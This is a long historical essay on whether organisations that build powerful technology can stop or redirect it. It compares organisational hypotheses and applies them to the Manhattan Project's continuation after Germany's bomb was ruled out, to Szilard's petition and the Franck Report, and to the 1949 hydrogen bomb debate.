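# Whether organisations able to build powerful technology can also halt or redirect it

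## What building a technology and stopping it each require

Organisations have built nuclear weapons, biological weapons, spacecraft, industrial chemicals and artificial intelligence, sometimes very quickly. Some later had reason to stop, because the original purpose had gone, the technology had turned out more dangerous than its makers expected, or a government had told them to. South Africa stopped and dismantled its finished nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union secretly continued its biological weapons programme after signing a treaty against such weapons.

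The difference may come from what made these organisations good at building. A large staff with one goal, a tight schedule and a clear chain of command will usually build a machine sooner than a loosely organised one. It is less clear what such a staff will do when there is a case for stopping. Its members may be disciplined enough to carry out a stop order easily, but too committed to the goal for any of them to give one.

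### What counts as stopping, and who can order it

A halt ends work on a technology with no plan to resume it. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union each halted work on "death dust", radioactive material for use as a weapon without a nuclear explosion. Matthijs Maas's essay *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) includes it among many technologies that people delayed, dropped or never built. A pause stops work for a set time or until a stated condition holds. In 1974 a group of biologists called for a pause in certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, until scientists could meet and judge the hazards.

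Redirecting means moving the same people, facilities or money to a different technology or purpose. In the early 1990s DARPA, the American military's research agency, ended a ten-year programme to develop "machines that think" and, as Maas recounts, moved the funding to applied computing such as the modelling of nuclear explosions. Restraint means choosing not to build or use a technology when one could. For example, nobody built the bomb planned by the physicist Edward Teller, which would have been some 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima.

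A pause leaves the team and the plant in place, so it costs less than a halt and is easier to undo. Redirection gives the staff other work, which removes one reason for them to resist the change.

A decision to stop a technology can come from different levels. The leader of a project can shelve a design. The parent organisation, whether a company, an agency or a ministry, can close the project and reassign its people. Above both, a government can forbid the work across its territory, or the members of a scientific field can agree not to do certain experiments, though they have few ways to enforce the agreement. The builder is the organisation or project that develops the technology, and the overseer is anyone above or outside it who can order it to stop, such as a president, funder, regulator or board. The same body can be both, as when a company's board oversees its laboratories and answers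 to a regulator for what they do.

It matters whether one company or a larger group decides to stop, because their interests can differ. March (1991) observed in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* that what is good for an organisation is not always good for the larger social system. A company may lose by stopping even when everyone else gains. It may also harm itself by stopping and achieve little, because its competitors remain free to continue.

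### Four steps

Stopping a technology involves four steps: noticing a reason to stop, deciding to stop, carrying out the decision, and keeping to it. These steps are a way to compare very different cases and do not come from a published theory. Separating them is useful because an organisation can manage one step and fail at the next.

Noticing that a technology may need to be stopped depends on someone looking for bad news or changed circumstances, and on the news reaching a person with power. Deciding to stop takes authority and a willingness to accept the loss. Carrying out the decision can be a large technical job that involves closing plants, destroying stocks, accounting for materials and finding other work for staff. Keeping to the decision is an open-ended task, because new leaders arrive and rivals catch up.

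David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, set two conditions for avoiding a technology's harms, which Croy (1996) quotes in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. People must know that the technology has or will have harmful effects, and they must be able to change it so as to avoid them. These conditions roughly match two items on this list, noticing the harm and carrying out the change, but they omit deciding to act and keeping to that decision. An organisation can fail at either of those even when it knows about the harm and has every means to act.

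March divided what organisations do into exploration, which includes search, experimentation, risk taking and discovery, and exploitation, which includes refinement, production, efficiency and execution. Building a new technology requires exploration to find a design that works and exploitation to produce it on time. Stopping one also seems to require exploration, because people have to look beyond the current plan to notice that a goal no longer makes sense, and exploitation, because dismantling a plant is a matter of execution.

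### The conflict hypothesis

The qualities that help an organisation build a technology may also make it harder to stop. When an organisation has a single goal, everyone knows what to work on, but nobody has the job of asking whether the goal still makes sense. Secrecy keeps out critics as well as rivals. On a tight schedule, any pause looks like failure. Committed staff work long hours and have the most to lose if the work ends. Managers who have already spent heavily may spend more because they feel responsible for the earlier spending, which psychologists call escalation of commitment.

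In 1984, the sociologists Michael Hannan and John Freeman gave the best-known theoretical reason to expect this. Their theory of structural inertia holds that the routines that make an organisation reliable also make it resistant to change. Kelly and Amburgey (1991) set out the theory as a chain of causes. Customers, funders and regulators favour organisations that perform reliably and can account for their actions. To do both, an organisation needs a structure that it can reproduce from day to day, which it gets by formalising its goals and standardising its routines. Such a structure resists change, especially in older and larger organisations. Attempts to change an organisation's core become rarer, and those that do occur raise the risk that the organisation fails.

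Hannan and Freeman used "core" to mean things such as an organisation's stated goals, forms of authority and main technology. A diversified company may close one project without changing its core. Halting changes all of these at once for an organisation that exists to build one thing. If the theory applies to stopping, single-purpose builders should resist a halt more than companies with other lines of business.

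March argued that exploitation brings quicker, surer and closer returns than exploration, so an organisation that learns from experience gets better at what it already does. This improvement raises the rewards of doing the same thing again. March concluded that an organisation can become so competent at an inferior activity that it excludes better ones it has seldom tried. *From Deterministic Dynamos to Seamless-Web Systems* (Hughes, 1991) gives an example from weapons work. The engineers at Charles Stark Draper's missile guidance laboratory believed that their own history had biased them towards problems of accuracy, at times at the expense of reliability and cost.

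March also built a small simulation, and it bears closely on noticing. The world consists of 30 facts, each either +1 or −1. Fifty members of an organisation hold beliefs about them, some right, some wrong and some blank, and the organisation has an official set of beliefs, the code, which starts out blank. In each period a member who disagrees with the code on some fact adopts the code's view with probability *p*₁, the rate of socialisation. The code in turn learns from those members who know more than it does. Where most of them disagree with it, the chance that it keeps its old view is

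(1 − *p*₂)^*k*

where *p*₂ is the rate at which the code learns and *k* is the number of these better-informed members who disagree minus the number who agree. More dissenters mean a better chance of correction. But if *p*₁ is high, members take over the code's errors before the code has learned from them, *k* shrinks, and the errors stay. In repeated runs, organisations that socialised their members slowly ended up knowing more. The best results by far came from a code that learned fast from members who were slow to adopt it. A crash project that brings in hundreds of people and quickly gets them all believing in its purpose sits at the wrong end of this model. It is only a model, though. March was writing about knowledge in general and tested nothing about stopping.

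Thomas Hughes, an American historian of technology, used the term technological momentum for the tendency of a large technical system to keep growing in the direction it has taken. He counted turbines, high-voltage grids, utility management, university engineering departments, investment banks, regulators and public opinion as parts of the electric power system. These parts adjust to one another, so anyone who wants to change the system's course has to change many of them. Large firms also buy up their suppliers and try to control their workers' unions, according to *Momentum*, an introduction to the idea. Hughes had seen the effect on individual firms while writing a biography of the inventor Elmer Sperry, who rarely found an established manufacturer willing to give up a product line in which it had invested skill, knowledge and capital. Several times, Sperry had to set up a new company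 instead.

Momentum in this sense is a tendency that people can overcome. The review *Does Technology Drive History?* explains that Hughes offered it as a middle position between the view that technology drives society and the view that society shapes technology at will. In *Reconfiguration, Contestation, and Decline*, Sovacool, Lovell and Ting have since added later phases to Hughes's sequence, in which mature systems change form, meet opposition and shrink.

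In a 1980 book, Collingridge argued that people can easily control a technology early in its life but do not yet know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time they do, "control has become costly and slow". His example was the car, which designers could have changed with little trouble in 1908, when nobody could have foreseen leaded petrol or smog. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, explain why the later stage is so hard. Other technologies come to depend on the first one, competitors all race to improve the same design and neglect the alternatives, and experts with a stake in it deflect criticism. Long lead times, large units, heavy capital costs and specialised plant also make mistakes more expensive. Collingridge traced these last four features through high-rise housing, nuclear power, irrigation schemes and the space shuttle. He proposed favouring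 decisions where people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply and correct it at small cost.

Croy objected, fairly, that if nobody can predict a technology's effects early on, nobody can estimate what it would cost to keep it correctable either, so Collingridge's advice gives a developer little to go on. People can usually predict some of the effects, however. The consequences of the electric car were much easier to forecast in 1990 than those of the petrol car had been in 1908. Croy also thought it could be reasonable to accept less flexibility when time is short, as in the race to the Moon. Builders of dangerous technologies have often believed they were in a similar race.

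If the conflict hypothesis is right, the most focused and best-funded builders should be the slowest to notice a reason to stop and the least likely to act on it, and their reluctance should grow with the time and money they have put in. When they do stop, it should usually be because newcomers or outsiders pushed for it. A secretive, single-minded builder that stopped promptly on its own initiative would count against the hypothesis, as would a series of loosely organised, open, poorly funded projects that proved just as hard to end.

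### The shared-capacity hypothesis

Stopping a technology also takes work, and an organisation that does other work well may do this well too. Discipline means that people follow an order to stop, and a clear chain of command means that someone can give that order and everyone knows who that is. Technical competence helps people recognise a danger early and later dismantle a plant without an accident.

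Much the same theory can support this view. Hannan and Freeman argue that the organisations that survive are reliable and can account for their actions. A government that wants proof that a stockpile is gone needs that kind of organisation, with complete records and settled procedures. March lists execution among the things that practice improves. A decision that is easy to correct, in Collingridge's sense, requires someone who can find the mistake. That takes monitoring, and a weak organisation may lack the money and expertise for it.

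If this hypothesis is right, organisations that are good at building technology should also be good at stopping it, and failures to stop should resemble ordinary bad management, with lost warnings, unclear responsibility and orders that nobody followed up. An organisation that was excellent at building, saw the warning and continued anyway would be evidence against the hypothesis. A programme that used its discipline to hide work it had promised to end would be stronger evidence, because it had the necessary capacity and used it to avoid stopping.

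The two hypotheses can both be true if they apply to different steps. Commitment and secrecy would mainly hinder an organisation before the decision to stop, when people have to notice a problem and face it, while discipline would mainly help it carry out the decision afterwards. How efficiently an organisation shuts down a programme is therefore weak evidence of whether it would ever have chosen to do so.

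### The outside-authority hypothesis

Perhaps the builder's character hardly matters, because an overseer decides whether to build the technology or stop it, and the builder goes along.

Hughes's own history of electricity offers some support. Early in the twentieth century, greater London had 65 electrical utilities, 70 generating stations and 49 types of supply system, while Chicago had a single consolidated network. Hughes traced London's fragmentation to a series of laws, passed by Parliament from 1882 onwards, that kept electricity supply within local government boundaries. He found no shortage of scientific or engineering skill in Britain. British engineers protested against the boundaries but had to build within them.

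The philosopher Anders Sandberg surveyed attempts to ban or restrict technologies and concluded, in *Differential Technology Development*, that bans can work when the technology needs large, expensive and visible infrastructure or has an obvious use, when few people want it, or when there is a single point of decision and enforcement. They tend to fail when people can develop the technology cheaply and out of sight, when the incentives to have it are strong, or when many parties are involved. A restriction can also fail to cover everyone who funds the research. From 1996 the US Congress barred federal money from research that created, destroyed or harmed human embryos, but private funders continued to support it, and some states funded it themselves to keep it from moving abroad.

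Large installations probably make a builder less willing to stop a technology but make it easier for an overseer to force a stop, because a large plant is painful for its owner to abandon and hard to hide from an inspector. This is consistent with both Collingridge's view that large, costly plant makes a technology hard to give up and Sandberg's view that it makes a ban easier to enforce. Maas names strong ownership by a single institution among the features that seem to have helped past restraint, along with public aversion and a long wait before any profitable use. In 2022, Maas judged that AI has these features weakly or not at all.

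If overseers decide whether a technology is stopped, very different kinds of builders should stop when ordered to and continue otherwise. It would count against this hypothesis if two builders received the same order from the same overseer and only one obeyed, or if a builder stopped at a real loss to itself with no order and no prospect of one. Another difficulty is that overseers often learn about a technology from the people building it. If a president signs an order after hearing only the builder's account of the facts, the president has the formal authority, but the builder has made much of the decision.

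### Whether stopping only delays

The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed the technological completion conjecture in *The Future of Humanity* (2009). It is the view that people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide, so long as scientific and technological effort does not effectively cease. If it is right, it matters less whether organisations can halt or redirect the technology they build. Sandberg illustrates the conjecture with Charles Babbage, who designed a programmable mechanical calculator in the nineteenth century. Engineers had built most of it by 1991.

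The conjecture is compatible with all three hypotheses because it concerns what a halt achieves and leaves open whether an organisation can carry one out. It implies that someone will eventually resume the work after any halt. An important capability that was feasible and wanted but that nobody ever obtained would count against it. However, the conjecture sets no deadline, so no delay is long enough to refute it. Historical cases can only show how long the delays lasted.

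Sandberg also reads the conjecture as leaving more room for restraint than it first seems to, because an advanced civilisation satisfies it by being able to achieve a capability if it needs or wants to, even if it never does. Delay can also be very valuable if it changes the order in which technologies arrive. Sandberg points out that nothing in principle prevented people from inventing vaccines before they began long sea voyages, which would have spared the Americas enormous epidemics. Halting a dangerous project may gain only time, and the value of that time depends on what others do with it.

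### Two traps in the evidence

Halted projects may have been the less valuable ones. Most countries banned human reproductive cloning after the birth of Dolly the sheep, and Sandberg attributes the success of those bans to very low demand. A 1977 treaty forbids military weather modification, and the weapon has never appeared, but the cloud seeding that armed forces had tried in Vietnam was already unreliable. Such cases make stopping look easier than it is, because they show that people can give up what they do not much want. The harder test is a technology that the builder or its rivals still valued when the work ended. What people wrote at the time about its prospects is better evidence of how much they valued it than what they said afterwards, when it suited them to exaggerate or play down what they had given up.

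Abandoned projects also leave fewer records, which causes an error in the opposite direction. A proposal that a committee turned down may survive only as a footnote, while a weapon that was built has a factory, a budget and a place in the history books. Maas argues that people therefore underestimate how often restraint has happened. Even when they know of a case, they tend to misread it, assuming that the technology was never viable and that the state would otherwise have raced to build it. People make this assumption when they apply the caution about low-value projects to every case without checking. Maas reports that states abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they undertook or considered. The width of that range suggests that abandoned programmes are hard to count.

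Poor records can also lead people to believe in bans that never existed. Sandberg finds little evidence that the Ottoman Empire ever comprehensively banned printing, though writers on technology bans often cite a prohibition that supposedly lasted until 1727. Sandberg suspects that Europeans told this story to explain why the empire had fallen behind. In England, according to Maas, people avoided mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them.

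## The Manhattan Project after Germany's bomb was ruled out

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs for the United States, lost its original purpose before it finished a bomb. Many of its scientists had joined because they feared that Germany would build one first. By the end of 1944, Allied investigators had found that Germany had no bomb, and Germany surrendered in May 1945. The project tested a bomb in July, and American aircraft dropped two on Japan in August.

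### How the project was organised

The American effort began badly under a committee that ran it for three years on little money. Its head, Lyman Briggs, received a British report on how to build a bomb and filed it away without showing it to the scientists. In *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2022) dates the turnaround to September 1942, when General Leslie Groves took charge and the project received an AA-1 rating, which gave it high priority for scarce wartime supplies. The government spent over a hundred times as much on the project in the next three years as in the previous three.

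By the end of August 1945 the Manhattan Project had cost $1.83 billion, or about $30 billion in 2016 prices. The whole project cost no more than nine days of American war spending. About two-thirds of the money went on building plants and only about 8% on science. At its peak in June 1944 the project employed about 125,000 people, almost one in every thousand Americans. Working conditions were bad and many people left, so around 500,000 worked on it at some point.

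When the scientists could not tell which method would work, the project tried several at once. It developed both a uranium bomb and a plutonium bomb, along with competing ways of enriching the uranium. This was expensive, but American crews dropped one bomb of each type within three days of each other. Ord attributes the timing partly to accurate scheduling and partly to a budget large enough to rescue whichever type fell behind.

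Groves also limited each worker's knowledge to what the job required. Many of the staff did not know that they were making a bomb, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard’s Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016). President Roosevelt had given nuclear policy to a small political committee, and the science administrator Vannevar Bush told the scientists who did know about the bomb not to discuss policy or suggest ideas. Very few people therefore both understood the project and were allowed to question whether it should continue.

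### Changing the design

In the summer of 1944, Los Alamos, the laboratory in New Mexico that designed the bombs, found that its gun design would not work with plutonium. Its director, Robert Oppenheimer, dropped the plutonium gun and within weeks had redirected the laboratory's people, money and buildings to implosion, a much more difficult method.

The laboratory could turn to implosion more easily because scientists had already considered it and nobody had to give up the goal. Ord suspects that if the scientists had foreseen the problem earlier, they might have abandoned plutonium altogether because implosion looked so hard. By 1944 they had invested too much in plutonium to drop it lightly, and in this case persisting worked.

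The project was less flexible in its work on centrifuges for enriching uranium. Its engineers gave up on them after trying only small changes to one basic design. After the war, small teams in the United States and the Soviet Union made centrifuges work using techniques that had been available all along.

The scientists could also respond quickly to a technical danger. In 1942 Edward Teller noticed that the heat of a nuclear explosion might, in theory, start a reaction that would spread through the air or the sea. Oppenheimer told his superior, Arthur Compton, who later recalled thinking that it would be better to accept Nazi rule than to run such a risk. The team immediately did more calculations and satisfied themselves that it could not happen. Ord gives them credit for checking but notes that secrecy ruled out external review and that the scientists had a strong motive to reach a reassuring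 answer. Still, they knew what to calculate and had the people to do it, whereas nobody at Los Alamos had the job of watching for when Germany stopped being a threat.

### When the German threat disappeared

Fear of a German bomb prompted the American and British projects, but Ord finds that neither country spied much on Germany's. After the Normandy landings in 1944, the United States finally made a great effort to send investigators through western Europe ahead of its troops. In November 1944 this mission, code-named Alsos, seized papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany had no bomb and was not close to making one. The physicist Joseph Rotblat wrote in *The Early Days of Pugwash* (2001) that Germany had practically abandoned its project as early as 1942. If so, the threat had ended about two years before the Allies found out.

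Rotblat had come to Los Alamos with the British team. He believed that the only way to stop Hitler from using a bomb was to be able to retaliate with another. When he learned late in 1944 that the Germans had given up their bomb project, he resigned, and he left before Christmas. He describes the decision in *Rotblat Account*, an extract from his 1985 article "Leaving the Bomb Project". Security officers had compiled a thick file of spying allegations against him, and according to Pugwash History's *Rotblat* (2009), he was not allowed to tell his colleagues why he was leaving. He was the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds, and because he could not tell his colleagues his reasons, his example could not persuade anyone else.

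Rotblat's 1985 article also gives his explanation of why the others stayed. The reason he heard most often was curiosity about whether their calculations were right, and these scientists thought debate about using the bomb could wait until after the test. Others hoped the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Some agreed that the work should have stopped but feared for their careers. Most, in Rotblat's opinion, had no moral doubts and were content to let other people decide. Rotblat was writing forty years later and had a stake in how his colleagues compared with him, but at least one colleague's memory supports his account. Richard Feynman told the BBC near the end of his life that in the rush to finish he had forgotten to think about why he joined.

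The news about Germany also spread slowly within the project. In June 1945 a group of scientists in Chicago wrote that they had been "living in constant apprehension" about German progress until the last day of the European war, more than five months after the Alsos mission seized the Strasbourg papers. These scientists had reason to reconsider only when Germany surrendered, about ten weeks before the first bomb was tested.

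### The protest from Chicago

Organised dissent began at the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, whose scientists had designed the reactors that made plutonium and the chemical process for extracting it. *Why the United States did not demonstrate the Bomb's power* (von Hippel and Yoshida, 2016) reports that they started to think about the future of nuclear weapons once they had finished those tasks. They also had more time for second thoughts than their colleagues at the other sites (Arms Control Wonk, 2011). The conflict hypothesis predicts this, since the doubts came from people who no longer had a deadline.

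A committee of seven, chaired by the physicist James Franck, finished its report on 11 June. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) argued that a surprise attack on Japan would destroy the trust needed for an international agreement on nuclear weapons. It proposed demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island before representatives of the Allied nations. The United States could then offer not to use the weapon if other countries joined in controlling it. If Japan still refused to surrender, the Allies and the American public might approve an attack.

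The committee also had an argument for those who thought no agreement was possible. Without one, an arms race would begin as soon as the world knew that the bomb worked, so it would be better to keep other countries guessing for a few years while the United States built up its lead.

The committee also expected the objection that Congress and the public would want a return on so much taxpayers' money. It replied that the United States held large stocks of poison gas without using them, and that the public accepted this. The committee said the plants and nuclear materials could go to peaceful uses such as power production. Franck and his colleagues therefore proposed restraint in using the bomb and an eventual redirection of the industry, but they did not ask the project to stop making bombs in the meantime.

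Franck took the report to Washington on 12 June to give it to Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, but one of Stimson's aides kept him away with a false excuse. Compton sent it on with a covering letter. By then the Interim Committee, which advised Stimson on nuclear policy, had largely decided what to recommend. Minutes and memoranda in *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II* (Burr, 2005) show that its members had agreed on 31 May that the best kind of target was a war plant surrounded by workers' houses. By 6 June the committee's secretary had recorded its support for an attack without warning.

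Stimson asked the committee's scientific panel for its opinion. Its members, Compton, Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi and Ernest Lawrence, were all leaders of the work under review. On 16 June the Scientific Panel (1945) recommended telling Britain, Russia, France and China about the bomb before using it, but said it could suggest no demonstration likely to end the war. The four men also recognised an obligation to use the weapon to help save American lives. As von Hippel and Yoshida point out, Franck's group had wanted to show the bomb to the Allies to prevent an arms race, but the panel instead considered whether showing it to Japan would bring surrender. On 21 June the Interim Committee confirmed its earlier position.

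Leo Szilard, a member of Franck's committee, had helped start the project in 1939 by drafting a letter to Roosevelt for Albert Einstein to sign. In the spring of 1945 he took his objections to James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state, who refused to pass them to President Truman. Szilard then wrote a petition. The first version, dated 3 July, asked Truman not to use atomic bombs at that stage of the war, and 59 people in Chicago signed it. Szilard softened the request to gain wider support. The final version, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), is dated 17 July and has 70 signatures, including his own. It asked Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had seen detailed surrender terms and refused them, and even then to weigh the moral responsibilities.

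At Oak Ridge, the uranium enrichment site in Tennessee, Szilard's petition spread quickly until the military authorities stopped it on security grounds. At Los Alamos, Oppenheimer persuaded Teller not to circulate it, saying that scientists had no business applying political pressure. Groves insisted that it go through official channels. The chain of command that helped him build quickly also let him control what reached the president. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, the petition went from Szilard to Compton, then to the army officer Kenneth Nichols and then to Groves, who did not forward it to Stimson's office until August. An assistant there filed it, and neither Stimson nor Truman ever saw it. (Ord says it went through Byrnes, apparently confusing it with Szilard's earlier approach.)

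Gene Dannen, who transcribed the petition, concludes that officials later retaliated against the signers using two undated lists held in the same archive file. The lists sort the signers into "Important" and "Not Important" and often give the date on which they left the project.

In the same month, Compton asked for a poll of the Chicago scientists. About two-thirds of the eligible academic staff (150 people) voted. Daniels (1945) reported their choices to him in *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists*.

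| Option | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Use the bomb in whatever way would most effectively bring a prompt surrender at the lowest cost in American forces' lives | 23 | 15% |
| Give a military demonstration in Japan, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
| Give an experimental demonstration in the United States with Japanese representatives present, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
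| Demonstrate the bomb publicly but make no military use of it | 16 | 11% |
| Keep the new weapons as secret as possible and do not use them in this war | 3 | 2% |

Both sides can cite these figures. About 83% wanted some kind of demonstration, but 87% chose an option that eventually allowed full military use. The most popular choice was vague, because a "military demonstration in Japan" could mean an attack on a small military target or an explosion over empty land. None of the options was to stop developing the bomb, and even the last, which three people chose, meant continuing the work in secret.

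### The order of 10 August

*Official Bombing Order, July 25, 1945*, which Groves (1945) drafted, allowed crews to drop more atomic bombs after the first as soon as the project's staff had them ready. Nobody needed to make a new decision before the attack on Nagasaki on 9 August or before any later attack.

In a memorandum the next day, Groves (1945) told General George Marshall, the army's chief of staff, that manufacture of the next bomb was four days ahead of schedule. Groves expected to ship its last parts on 12 or 13 August, and crews could drop it in the first good weather after the 17th or 18th. Marshall wrote on the memorandum that nobody was to release it over Japan "without express authority from the President". That afternoon Truman told his cabinet that he had ordered the atomic bombing to stop. Henry Wallace, the secretary of commerce, wrote in his diary that Truman found the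 thought of killing another 100,000 people too horrible. The historian Alex Wellerstein, in *The Most Awful Responsibility*, accepts the diary as accurate and thinks that concern for civilians was Truman's real motive.

The rule on using the bomb thus changed within a day, but work on the bomb did not stop as quickly. *The Third Core's Revenge* (Wellerstein, 2013) quotes a conversation of 13 August in which an officer of the project said that a bomb was ready to ship, pending an order. The physicist Lawrence Litz remembered working for about 24 hours straight to cast its plutonium, because nobody was sure that Japan would surrender. Truman's order did not cover conventional weapons, and large firebombing raids continued until the surrender.

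Sources disagree about who held the bomb back in New Mexico, and when. According to Groves's records, he and Marshall agreed to delay shipment until noon on 13 August. The George C. Marshall Foundation's *Not to Be Released ... Without Express Authority from the President* (2023) recounts that when the deadline passed, Groves could reach neither Marshall nor Stimson and held the shipment on his own responsibility. If this is true, the head of the project exceeded his instructions in order to prolong a pause, which is the opposite of what the conflict hypothesis predicts. But Wellerstein is sceptical, because documents from that week show Groves doing all he could to get the next bomb ready. According to an article by Stanley Goldberg, summarised on Warbird Forum, Oppenheimer halted the loading of the plutonium on to a truck earlier, on the morning of 10 August. That is hard to reconcile with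 Wellerstein's evidence that the laboratory cast the plutonium around the 13th.

Truman had ordered a pause and could end it whenever he chose. On 14 August, hours before he learned of Japan's surrender, he told a British diplomat that he saw no alternative to dropping an atomic bomb on Tokyo, according to National Geographic (2020). The pause had lasted four days, and the next bomb would not have been ready to drop for at least another three. The order is good evidence that a president could take control of the weapon quickly, but it provides little evidence about whether he could have kept to a decision that required him to give something up.

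### Momentum or the war with Japan

Some historians think the project's momentum carried it through to the bombing of Hiroshima. Not Even Past finds very little documentary evidence that Truman ever actively decided to drop the bomb, and says he merely did not stop a process already under way when he became president in April 1945. In the discussion Burr summarises, Barton Bernstein argues that Truman never questioned the assumption that the United States would use the bomb, and Robert Norris describes his decision as one not to override existing plans. Gar Alperovitz and Martin Sherwin disagree and argue that he made a real choice between forms of diplomacy and warfare.

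The money already spent probably added to the pressure. Szilard reported that Byrnes told him Congress would want to know what it had got for two billion dollars. Ord calls this a terrible reason, amounting to vanity, a sunk-cost fallacy or, at best, a concern for votes. Byrnes's remark fits escalation of commitment, but it concerns one politician and was reported by Szilard, who was arguing against him at the time. It also explains the use of the bomb better than the decision to finish building it.

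By late 1944 there was a sound economic argument for finishing the bomb. The project spent about half of its total budget that year, and most of the plants already existed. Stopping would have recovered none of that money, and finishing would have cost relatively little, so a leader who ignored past spending could still have chosen to continue, provided that the bomb had a use.

The Manhattan Project still had a purpose after Germany's bomb was ruled out, because the United States was still at war with Japan. In February 1945, more than two months before Germany surrendered, American commanders chose the Pacific island of Tinian as the base for the atomic bombers. In April Groves wrote in a report for Truman that Japan "is and was always expected" to be the target. Groves may have overstated this with "always", since he was writing when Germany was nearly beaten, but the United States was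 preparing to use the bomb from Tinian. Even Szilard accepted in his petition that the war had to end quickly and that atomic attacks might be an effective way to fight it. Deterring Germany, the purpose that had mattered most to scientists such as Rotblat and Szilard, was no longer a reason to continue. The people with authority over the project had another reason, so momentum is not needed to explain why they kept going.

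The officials above Groves could also change the plan. Stimson, with Truman's support, removed Kyoto from the target list because of its cultural importance. Groves had wanted to bomb it first, and nearly twenty years later he still regarded the decision as interference. Both this episode and the order of 10 August support the outside-authority hypothesis, because they show that Groves's superiors had the power to overrule him. The project continued after Germany's defeat because those superiors did not want to stop it.

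However, the war with Japan cannot explain why work continued after 15 August. Six days later the physicist Harry Daghlian received a fatal dose of radiation at Los Alamos while experimenting with the plutonium meant for the third bomb. At the end of the month the laboratory was making plutonium parts for another, with completion due on 5 September. Some officials were already thinking beyond the war in September 1944, when Bush and his colleague James Conant warned Stimson about a future arms race and the possibility of hydrogen bombs, and urged international inspection. In May 1945 Stimson was calling the bomb a "master card" in dealing with the Soviet Union. Technological momentum is a better explanation for this period, when the plants and laboratories already existed and the government had not yet decided what they were for. But the rivalry with the Soviet Union, which would outlast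 the Manhattan Project, was becoming a third reason to continue.

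## The hydrogen bomb and reactor safety at the US Atomic Energy Commission

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), a civilian agency, took over the Manhattan Project's laboratories and plants in January 1947. In 1949 its scientific advisers recommended against developing the hydrogen bomb. In the early 1970s many of its safety researchers doubted that emergency cooling would work in the reactors it was licensing. The AEC went ahead both times, with the bomb on the president's orders and with the licensing by its own decision.

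Five commissioners appointed by the president voted on the AEC's policy, and contractors did most of the work. In 1952 the AEC had about 6,700 employees, and its contractors had about 135,000 (Walker 1992, *Containing the Atom*). Congress supervised the agency through the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which had eighteen members from both houses and whose recommendations Congress generally accepted. The AEC therefore oversaw its laboratories, and the president and the Joint Committee oversaw the AEC.

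### The advice against the hydrogen bomb

An atomic bomb gets its energy by splitting heavy atoms such as uranium. A hydrogen bomb, or "Super", uses an atomic bomb to make hydrogen atoms fuse. Scientists at wartime Los Alamos had suggested the idea, but it remained a low priority until Truman announced on 23 September 1949 that the Soviet Union had exploded an atomic bomb. On 5 October, AEC commissioner Lewis Strauss called for an all-out effort to build the Super and asked the commission to consult its scientific advisers, according to Time's *THE ATOM*. Strauss later took credit for starting the debate in his *Letter to President Harry S Truman* (1949).

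Those advisers made up the General Advisory Committee, which Congress had created in 1946 and Oppenheimer chaired. The other members at its October meeting were the physicists Enrico Fermi, Isidor Rabi and Lee DuBridge, the chemist James Conant, the metallurgist Cyril Smith, the engineer Hartley Rowe and the president of Bell Laboratories, Oliver Buckley. A ninth member, the chemist Glenn Seaborg, was in Europe. Several members had helped to build the first atomic bombs, and Oppenheimer and Fermi had sat on the scientific panel that advised on their use in 1945.

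In its report of 30 October, the General Advisory Committee (1949) gave the Super, a proposed hydrogen bomb, a better than even chance of working within five years with a concerted effort. Only a full test could settle whether a design worked. Once designers could ignite the fuel, they could make the bomb as powerful as they liked by adding deuterium, a cheap form of hydrogen. A version that an aircraft could carry would be hundreds of times as powerful as existing bombs and would damage hundreds of square miles. The members concluded that nobody could use such a weapon only against military targets.

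All eight opposed an all-out effort, but they disagreed about whether the United States should hold back regardless of what the Soviet Union did. Six of them, including Oppenheimer and Conant, wrote in one annex that nobody should ever produce the Super, which might become "a weapon of genocide". They doubted American work on it would deter the Soviet Union from building its own, and argued that if the Soviets used it, the United States could retaliate just as effectively with its large stock of atomic bombs. They also hoped American restraint would set an example and put some limit on how destructive war could become.

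Fermi and Rabi used stronger moral language in a second annex, calling the weapon "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light". They wanted Truman to invite other countries to join a pledge not to develop it. They thought existing instruments would probably detect a test by a country that broke the pledge, even without inspectors.

The committee opposed one weapon but did not want the AEC to build less overall. It asked for more work on battlefield atomic weapons, studies of how to produce more uranium and plutonium, and a new supply of neutrons that could, among other uses, make ingredients for improved atomic bombs. It is easier for builders to recommend giving up one weapon while expanding familiar work than to recommend closing their own laboratories.

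### Truman's decision

The commissioners split three to two when they wrote to Truman on 9 November. The chairman, David Lilienthal, opposed the Super, as did Sumner Pike and Henry Smyth. In *Development of a "Super" Bomb*, Lilienthal (1949) argued that the bomb would add nothing to the country's strength and would set back the administration's efforts for peace. Smyth pointed out that a decision to hold back would be easier to reverse than one to go ahead at full speed, which anticipates Collingridge's advice to prefer decisions that are easy to correct. Strauss and Gordon Dean wanted to approach the Soviet Union secretly about controlling weapons of mass destruction and, if that failed, to build the bomb.

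There was a serious strategic case for building the hydrogen bomb. All five commissioners accepted that the Soviet Union knew the basic ideas and could probably build one in about the same time as the United States. Dean argued that renouncing the bomb would give the Soviet Union a potential monopoly and might shake western Europe's confidence, without any good effect on the Kremlin. Under threat of war, Soviet leaders might hesitate if they knew that a single American bomb could obliterate Moscow. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's senior military officers, believed that the Soviet Union would not hesitate to pursue the weapon. According to *H-Bomb, Decision to Build*, the Joint Chiefs complained that the scientists had exceeded their jurisdiction by advising on strategy.

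The commissioners also agreed that by 1956 the Super might not let the United States destroy a much larger area than it could by making more atomic bombs. Because an enemy could deliver a very large bomb by ship, the United States might be more vulnerable to the weapon than the Soviet Union.

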